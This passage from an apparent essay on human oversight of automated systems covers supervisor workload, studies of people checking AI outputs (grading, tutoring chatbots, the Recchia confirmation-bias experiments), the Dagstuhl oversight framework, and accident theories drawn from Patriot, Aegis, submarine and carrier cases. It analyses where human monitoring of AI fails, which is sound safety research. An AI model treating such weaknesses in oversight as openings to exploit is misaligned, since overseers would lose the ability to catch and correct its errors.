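Time becomes a problem when a person supervises several agents at once. Suppose that each of ten agents needs a decision every 20 minutes and that each decision takes three minutes:

10 × 3 ÷ 20 = 1.5

Suppose one person supervises ten AI agents, each agent needs a decision every twenty minutes, and each decision takes the person three minutes. The person would need an hour and a half for every hour the agents work. Six agents would take up 90 percent of the person's time, leaving almost none for a difficult case. If the agents became twice as fast and needed a decision every ten minutes, the limit would fall to three agents. These figures are invented, but in general, faster agents need more supervisors unless they ask for decisions less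 often or each check becomes quicker.

The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that the person can switch between agents' work without losing time. Operators who have not been following a process need minutes to rebuild their situation awareness. Requests may also arrive together, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

Overseers under such pressure may look at everything too briefly. For Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, computer scientists and psychologists checked how an AI system had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers:

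20 × 60 ÷ 82 ≈ 15 seconds each

Many overseers of the grading system tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or to concentrate on borderline grades. Afterwards they wanted a clearer idea of their role, more insight into how the system graded, a sense that their work mattered, and contact with other overseers. Training could meet the first two needs, but the others depend largely on how the employer organises the job.

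Reviewing a sample afterwards is another way to save time. In the 2026 study, eight university tutors spent three months overseeing a chatbot that helped 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and reported undesirable answers. If every student had one conversation a week, the minimum came to about a quarter of them:

8 × 5 ÷ 159 ≈ 25 percent

Sampling suits a chatbot whose mistakes a lecturer can correct the following week, but not an agent that can delete a database.

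The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their combined feedback before using it, and updated the chatbot with it only once. The researchers redesigned the screen so that tutors could select conversations by type and share examples with each other. Both changes helped, but the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Eight tutors on one course cannot represent all overseers, but their complaint fits Bainbridge's account of the operator's job, because people cannot get better at intervening if they never learn the results.

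### When the machine knows more than its supervisor

An agent may also do work that its supervisor could not have done. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this problem with questions that required specialist knowledge. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In their first experiment, 192 people recruited online chose between two answers to each question after talking to an AI model. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was actually right 75 percent of the time.

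Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Telling overseers to do their own research may therefore reassure them without making them more accurate.

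An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had more encouraging results. People working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation than skilful questioning, which was that participants could do well on factual questions by answering when they knew the subject and otherwise accepting the model's answer. Participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right, though this may be because they talked longer about harder questions. Relying on one's own knowledge stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

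The better the model, the harder it is for a checker to improve on it. With two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gains a point and rejecting a right one loses a point. Suppose that the checker catches half of the model's mistakes:

| Model's accuracy | Mistakes caught per 100 answers | Share of right answers the checker can reject before doing worse than the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12.5 | 17% |
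| 90% | 5 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

These experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are far more capable, so the lower rows of the table increasingly match the situation overseers face. A non-specialist who doubts one in 20 correct answers from a 99 percent accurate model would make the results less accurate.

The table gives all errors equal weight, though they are seldom equally serious. Catching one disastrous mistake may be worth many needless rejections. An overseer who is unsure can also ask an expert instead of reversing the answer. Training should therefore cover when to seek help and how to test a result independently, for example by running a program on cases with known answers. A general warning to be sceptical could do more harm than good.

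### The Dagstuhl framework

In 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the resulting framework. Its 20 authors include Linda Onnasch, who worked on the Berlin experiments.

They define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Having a trained person present therefore does not count as effective oversight by itself. They warn that a bad arrangement can create an illusion of control by making someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

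The framework separates the task from its oversight. In one example, a doctor uses AI software to look for bleeding in brain scans. The doctor and the software perform the task, while a senior radiologist and a safety officer oversee it. The radiologist audits the diagnoses, and the safety officer watches for a decline in the software's accuracy.

Oversight has at least three layers. People working in real time correct individual outputs before they cause harm. Others look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the way people use it. Compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. At Uber, the test driver was the real-time overseer, and the company had little functioning oversight at the layers above her.

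What overseers need to learn depends on what the organisation expects of them. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals:

| Goal | What the person must do |
|---|---|
| Handover | Take control when the system fails or reaches its limits |
| Error detection | Recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it |
| Synergy | Correct bad outputs and accept good ones, so that the pair does better than either alone |

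A safety driver mainly needs practice at taking over. A doctor reading an AI diagnosis needs medical knowledge and experience of the software's mistakes. For a person and a machine to do better together than either would alone, the person must also know when not to intervene, which Recchia's participants could not reliably judge. A single AI literacy course for all these people would probably leave out most of what each of them needs.

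The framework helps an organisation find gaps, and it comes with a template for recording who monitors what and who can intervene. But the paper includes no experiment showing that organisations using the framework have fewer accidents. Several layers of oversight could also fail together if they all rely on the same faulty data, as two Patriot batteries and their headquarters did in 2003.

### What designers settle before the operator arrives

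Americans for Responsible Innovation focuses on decisions made before the military fields a weapon, because it argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" after that. Modern AI learns its rules from data, so neither its designers nor its operators can reliably predict how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. The group wants Congress to make suppliers demonstrate a system's reliability and disclose its known failures before the Pentagon signs a contract.

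It also proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The figure is based partly on a study of drivers, who needed at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a traffic scene and gained little after seven. Commanders could waive the rule, and defences against very fast threats would be exempt.

The history of Patriot only partly supports this proposal. A five-second delay between readying the launchers and firing might have let Echo Battery's operators check the target's speed and save Lieutenant White. But Patriot was defending against ballistic missiles, a task the exemption is meant to cover. The group also says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, but the crew probably had about a minute, and their problem was a lack of reliable information.

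The case for certification is stronger. Training operators could not have made Uber's software expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and disclosing that MCAS relied on a single sensor might have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Trainers also learn from certification what to teach, since they cannot prepare people for failures that the supplier has not looked for or has not disclosed. The group accepts that operators need training as well as time, good displays and commanders who encourage them to question the machine. The Dagstuhl researchers also include design in their framework, so the two groups disagree mainly about where to start.

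*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to test an AI system and its human review together before anyone relies on them. The researchers, at the company Scale AI, ran 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient had developed kidney damage after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule determined which verdicts should go to a clinician. The researchers looked for the cheapest rule that would make the combined process at least 76 percent reliable, then tested it on cases they had held back.

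Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach the target, however, clinicians had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's cases but only 29.6 percent of the second's, a difference of 96 in every 1,000 audits. A buyer who compared only the accuracy scores would have missed this difference in staffing needs.

A test of this kind also needs an assumption about how well the reviewers do their job. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and its designers' rule sends 300 cases to a reviewer, including 80 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 75 percent of those 80 errors leaves 40 errors overall, while one who catches 40 percent leaves 68. Even a perfect reviewer leaves 20, because the rule never sent those cases for review. An organisation can reduce those 20 only by changing the agent or the rule. It can find out how many of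 the other 80 its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the cases they review.

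## Whether organisations can keep automation safe

An organisation can plant errors to find out how well its reviewers are working this month. To keep automation safe, it also has to train, test and listen to people for decades, through long periods when nothing goes wrong. Since the 1980s, scholars have argued about whether any organisation can do this with a hazardous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some technologies would have serious accidents however well people ran them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that a few organisations had run such technologies for years with hardly any accidents, and tried to learn how.

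### Why Perrow called accidents normal

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) compares technologies on two properties. Interactive complexity means faults in separate parts can combine in ways nobody planned for and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to recover. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in room bookings can usually be fixed the next day. A reactor has both properties. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve, a misleading light and two closed valves combined within minutes.

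Perrow argued that in such a system, small faults will sooner or later combine faster than operators can understand them. He called the result a normal accident because the system's design makes it inevitable, even if rare.

Adding backups may not help, since each one makes the system more complicated, and a single event can disable several of them. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators. Better management may not help either. A tightly coupled system needs central control and instant obedience, because nobody has time for discussion, but a complex system needs people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both needs.

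Scharre and Hawley both describe the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as normal accidents. The description fits the F-18 case fairly well, because interference between radars, matching false tracks and an ambiguous order combined. It fits the Tornado case less well, because testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Scharre accepts that the Army could have prevented that shootdown by correcting the fault.

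### The high-reliability reply

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports observations from American aircraft carriers. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations people of different ranks argue and negotiate almost as equals. Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to stop operations if he sees a danger, and nobody punishes him if he turns out to be wrong. Many people listen to the same radio channels for anything that departs from the routine. If these observations are right, an organisation can meet both of Perrow's needs by switching between central control and local judgement.

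*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) moved the theory's focus from structure to attention. It used the term "collective mindfulness" for how people in these organisations work. They look for small signs of failure, distrust simple explanations and keep track of what is happening on the front line. They also prepare to recover from surprises and let experienced colleagues take decisions in a crisis.

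The theories make different predictions, but each leaves its defenders a way to explain away bad evidence:

| | Normal accident theory | High-reliability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Complex, tightly coupled systems eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them | Organisations with the right habits have far fewer accidents than others with similar systems |
| Evidence against it | Such a system runs for a very long time without one | Organisations with these habits have as many accidents as the rest |
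| How a defender could explain this away | "Eventually" has no date, or the system was less complex than it looked | The habits must have lapsed before the accident |

Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have judged how complex an industry was partly from its accidents. He wrote that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity" without testing his scheme on new systems (quoted in Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2009).

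Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow's classification predicts accidents badly. He put aircraft in the most dangerous group, yet airliners seldom crash, and he rated mining as less complex, although it has killed many people. The mining deaths are weaker evidence than they seem, because Perrow was explaining accidents that come from unforeseen combinations of faults, and many deaths in mines have simpler causes.

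A submarine accident shows how high-reliability theory can be hard to test. In February 2001, USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing-school ship near Hawaii, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American anaesthesia safety foundation, crew members failed to question their captain, and the culture aboard changed from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If so, an observer that morning could not have used the submarine's good reputation to predict how its crew would behave by the afternoon.

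### Submarines before and after 1963

The US Navy's submarine force is the favourite example of high reliability. In April 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's account in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the sea. Inspectors tested 145 of them during the last refit and found 14 percent substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. One or more probably burst, and spray short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks. This sequence closely resembles Perrow's idea of a normal accident.

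Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies every part of a submarine that keeps water out or helps it surface. Workers sign for each job, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the boat. Independent auditors check the work, and the Navy does not issue a certificate without written proof, however good the work is. Each year the people involved listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

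Scharre is wrong that the Navy has since operated for more than half a century without losing a single submarine. USS Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men, a loss that his quotation from Sullivan's testimony omits. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said that the programme would not have prevented the loss, but that judgement is open to doubt because nobody has established the cause for certain. The Navy has, however, never lost a certified submarine, as NAVSEA, its engineering command, also states.

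Sullivan's figures for the earlier period make the improvement look enormous. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. But those years include primitive early boats and two world wars. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, it lost three: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher. That is one every six years, and at that rate the Navy would have lost about ten more by 2026:

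63 years ÷ 6 ≈ 10

The Navy lost one submarine in the later period. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, the chance of three or more of the four losses since 1945 falling in the first 18 years would be only about 4 percent. This suggests a real improvement, but much less conclusively than Sullivan's comparison does. Ending the earlier period with the disaster that prompted the reform also makes that period look worse. The Navy also replaced its diesel boats with nuclear ones, so SUBSAFE cannot account for all of the improvement.

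The programme's history gives some support to both theories. Reviews in the mid-1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy's habits had decayed, as a pessimist would expect, but its auditors noticed before a submarine sank, and the Navy gave them an independent office.

SUBSAFE provides less evidence about supervising automation. Its inspectors have time to think and clear rules to apply when they examine welds and valves, while a missile operator may have a minute to interpret an ambiguous symbol. The programme also covers only watertightness and the ability to surface. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed after the people navigating made a serious mistake. The inspection system worked, in that the hull held and the submarine surfaced, but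 one sailor died.

### Carrier flight decks

Carrier crews have to act quickly, so their record is more relevant to operators who supervise automated systems. Before each landing, sailors adjust four braking machines to the aircraft's weight. The aircraft's hook then catches a cable attached to one of the machines. By April 1987, USS Enterprise had recovered aircraft 250,000 times, which required about a million adjustments. Rochlin and colleagues found no recorded case in which a wrong adjustment had caused the ship to lose an aircraft.

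They put the rate of serious errors at about one in a million. Experienced sailors had told them of six or seven in the whole fleet over 20 years. Enterprise averaged about 10,000 landings a year, so if the fleet had 14 carriers working at that rate, the total was:

14 × 10,000 × 20 × 4 = 11.2 million adjustments

6.5 ÷ 11.2 million ≈ 0.6 in a million

The estimate is about right, though it depends on sailors' memories and on my assumed fleet size.

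Sailors correct most wrong adjustments before an aircraft lands, and nobody records those.

Flight decks are also deadly in many other ways. Fires aboard Oriskany in 1966, Forrestal in 1967 and Enterprise itself in 1969 killed 206 men. The first two ships were fighting in Vietnam at the time. The Berkeley team arrived in the 1980s, after the Navy had learned from these disasters, so the good record they studied was real but fairly recent.

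The record is more impressive because the crew is young and almost all of it changes within about 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues attribute the record to long-serving chief petty officers, officers with experience of other carriers, and continuous training. Patriot units also had high turnover, but they had less daily practice in which to teach newcomers. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw higher risks. Gettysburg's shortened group exercise in 2024 was a similar saving.

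Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organisations can copy the carriers. Researchers studied the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without much consequence. The junior sailor's power to stop a landing is also a special case, because sending the aircraft round again is nearly always safe. A Patriot crew has no equally safe option, because holding fire is dangerous if the missile is real. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts accepts that the units her team first studied were parts of larger organisations and did not necessarily represent them.

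Skilled deck crews also depend on well-maintained equipment. In May 2025 the arresting gear on the aircraft carrier Truman failed during a landing in the Red Sea, and a fighter went over the side. Both aviators ejected safely. Navy investigators blamed poor maintenance, too few staff and the pace of operations.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear arsenal. He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, since no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan expected high-reliability theory to explain this success, but wrote that the evidence "reluctantly led me to the opposite view."

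He had found a long series of close calls. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came into view. In 1979 a training tape at the US air-defence headquarters again made officers think that an attack had begun, until other radars showed nothing. That people again confused an exercise with a real attack suggests that the organisation did not learn well from near misses.

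An optimist can reply that the safeguards worked every time. As Leveson and colleagues point out, readers can take Sagan's cases as proof of luck or of strong defences. The record itself cannot settle this. Scharre cites a count of at least 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody might have used a nuclear weapon. Suppose that each had a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster. The chance that all 13 would end harmlessly is:

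0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055, or about 5 percent

A clean record therefore makes a risk much above one in five unlikely, but it cannot rule out a risk of one in ten, which would still be intolerable. Near misses are more informative than the absence of disasters because there are more of them and investigators can see which safeguard stopped each one. The system has some depth of defence if a different safeguard works each time, but very little if it relies on an officer's hunch.

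Sagan also explains why military organisations find safety hard. They must be able to launch a weapon on command at any time without ever launching one by mistake, and measures that serve one aim often harm the other. Crews supervising air defences face the same conflict whenever they consider an uncertain track.

### Hawley's verdicts on armies

In his interviews for *Army of None*, Hawley accepted that some groups had achieved high reliability. He attributed the Aegis crews' success to daily practice and to leaders who feared a repeat of the Vincennes incident.

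He thought the US Army "too sloppy an organization" to insist on the same rigour. He complained, among other things, that it rushed to certify crews and frequently reassigned operators. Hawley adds in *Patriot Wars* that high-reliability groups often have to build a separate culture that puts them at odds with the organisation around them, which Patriot units had not done.

His evidence on the Army is good, since it comes from decades of work on Patriot, and outside researchers later found many of the same weaknesses. But "sloppy" is an impression, and he calls his account "a mostly personal story". He gives no error rates for comparing Army and Navy crews. He also has less direct experience of the Navy, and Gettysburg showed that daily use and anxious leaders do not always prevent a shootdown.

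He expected the Russian army to do worse. Judging from its history, he thought it would accept more casualties and friendly fire in return for killing more of the enemy. This was a general opinion, and he cited no data on Russian air-defence crews.

Scharre supports the claim by saying that Soviet and Russian submarines have far more accidents than American ones. Since SUBSAFE began, at least five Soviet or Russian submarines (K-129, K-8, K-219, Komsomolets and Kursk) have sunk at sea, apparently by accident, compared with one American submarine. But the Soviet fleet was much larger for most of the Cold War. If it averaged twice the size of the American fleet and the two were equally safe, it would still suffer at least five of six sinkings about a third of the time. Fires and reactor accidents are stronger evidence than sinkings. In 2008 a fire-suppression system released gas aboard Nerpa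 and killed 20 people, and in 2019 a fire killed 14 on another Russian submarine.

The loss of two airliners is more relevant evidence about an army's air defences than submarines, which reveal little about them. In July 2014 a Buk missile from a Russian army brigade's launcher destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. In December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed after Russian air-defence missiles exploded near it, killing 38 people. President Putin acknowledged the missiles' role in October 2025. The second case happened after Hawley spoke and fits what he expected. But the United States has also shot down an airliner, and nobody outside Russia knows how often Russian crews correctly held their fire, so these cases cannot establish that Russian crews make more mistakes per decision.

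Rochlin and colleagues made a more precise forecast in 1987, that the Soviet Navy would lose lives while learning to operate the large carrier it was then building. In late 2016 that ship, Admiral Kuznetsov, lost two fighters off Syria within about three weeks, both after trouble with the arresting gear. The pilots survived. Truman's loss in 2025 was similar, but the American fleet had made far more landings.

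### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley places present systems on a "dangerous middle ground", a phrase he takes from the psychologist Donald Norman. The machine is too unreliable to leave alone, but reliable enough that its operator loses practice and attention. An invented example shows how a better machine can then produce a worse result:

| Machine fails | Operator misses | Failures that get through, per 1,000 tasks |
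|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | 10% of failures | 1.0 |
| 1 task in 500 | 60% of failures | 1.2 |
| 1 task in 10,000 | All failures | 0.1 |

In the middle row, the machine has improved fivefold, but the operator is six times as likely to miss a failure. In the last row, the machine is so good that the operator no longer matters.

Whether real systems follow this pattern depends on how fast people's performance falls as machines improve. Laboratory studies show this decline, but aviation became much safer as automation spread, so the loss in human performance does not always outweigh the gain from automation. Hawley wrote in 2017 that systems would probably remain partly automated for the foreseeable future. Some have since moved closer to full automation, such as driverless robotaxis. Full automation is harder to achieve in weapons, because an enemy keeps changing the task.

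### Why peacetime reliability may not last in war

Scharre concludes that Aegis and submarine crews have managed dangerous systems safely, "at least during peacetime". He gives three reasons to doubt that militaries could do the same with fully autonomous weapons in war.

High-reliability organisations learn by doing the same work every day, but war is rare. An Aegis crew can test its rules against local air traffic, but not against a future battle. Lindsay similarly argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI systems have plenty of data, frequent practice and stable rules, whereas war is confusing and offers few chances to rehearse. Long wars do provide experience, as when fighting the Houthis exposed faulty IFF software that the Navy then repaired. Such experience helps later crews, but the first crew to meet a new problem has to handle it without it.

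War also brings an enemy who wants the system to fail, whereas a power company's managers may cut corners but do not sabotage its reactor. An enemy who finds a weakness in the automation can exploit it repeatedly until people notice and change the software or how they use it. Crews can shorten this period by rewriting their own rules, as Aegis crews do. Putting people in control does not remove the danger, because they can be deceived too. However, two crews may react differently to the same trick, while identical software is likely to make the same mistake everywhere.

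Scharre's last reason is that people make these organisations reliable, and a fully autonomous weapon has nobody present to intervene. This matters less for the supervised systems in most of the cases above, but a supervisor who has no time to act cannot intervene either. At Three Mile Island, people overrode pumps that were working correctly, which can be used to argue for automation, but only against dangers that engineers foresaw. Engineers can also design a reactor to shut down safely, while a weapon that shuts itself down may leave the people it protects exposed.

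The Berkeley researchers would probably accept part of this, since they wrote in 1987 that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime and that commanders then have to take certain risks.

### Accidents that begin with a software contract

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late because they examine the people who run a system, after contractors and procurement officials have already made many of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps, according to which 70 to 90 percent of such decisions are made in the concept stage. Operators often see the software too late to change it, as with Patriot's early interface.

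His clearest example is a Patriot battery that did not fire at a Scud missile in February 1991. The missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. The failure was not too complex to understand, and better drills would not have corrected the timing error.

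Ding also offers a different explanation for why the Vincennes crew believed Flight 655 was descending. According to one reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would have received the wrong aircraft's altitude. Ding argues that designers should have foreseen this confusion and provided an alert, though a follower of Perrow could call it a freak combination of events. In the 1970s, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor, had argued unsuccessfully for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The official inquiry mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

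In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had been confused about which station of a new touch-screen system controlled the steering and engines. The captain had got used to running the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards. This workaround added to the danger, although high-reliability theorists praise experienced people who work around bad procedures.

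For contrast, Ding describes the planning software that the US Air Force used in the Kabul evacuation of August 2021. The Air Force's own programmers had developed it in repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the programmers made several repairs within 12 hours.

Ding argues persuasively that inquiries should look at contracts as well as crews, and the faulty IFF software on Gettysburg supports him. His case that procurement explains accidents better than the other theories is weaker. He chose three accidents in which software played a part, and his only example of success lasted 17 days. By his own account, the Navy developed Aegis in the same rigid sequence as the Army developed Patriot. If Hawley is right that Aegis crews were much safer, the method of development cannot explain the difference. The Dhahran case also fits high-reliability theory reasonably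 well, since a known fault went uncorrected. Ding says these accidents have several overlapping causes and presents his theory partly as an explanation of how the other problems arise.

### Critics of the two-sided debate

Leveson and colleagues, who come mainly from engineering, think both camps have confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, whereas a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable loss. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed even though every part worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Uber's car in Tempe likewise delayed braking for a second because its designers had programmed it to.

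Backups and careful crews protect mainly against parts that break or people who slip up, and much less against flaws in the design itself. Leveson and colleagues regard backups as one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove the hazard, simplify the design, separate its parts or add interlocks that block a dangerous action, such as the firing key on an Aegis ship.

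On this view, Perrow is wrong to treat accidents as inevitable across a whole industry, because engineers can choose how complex and tightly coupled each design will be. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers left large distances between aircraft and divided the sky into separate sectors. These choices mean the system is not tightly coupled, so high-reliability theorists are wrong to cite it as a refutation of Perrow.

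Leveson and colleagues also reject the advice that an organisation should put safety first. Most organisations exist for some other purpose, and a company can remove all the risk of a chemical plant only by not building it. Spacing aircraft further apart means fewer landings, and giving a Patriot crew longer to decide means some missiles get closer. Managers and commanders have to decide how much of these losses to accept, and revisit that decision as the equipment, the crews and the enemy change.
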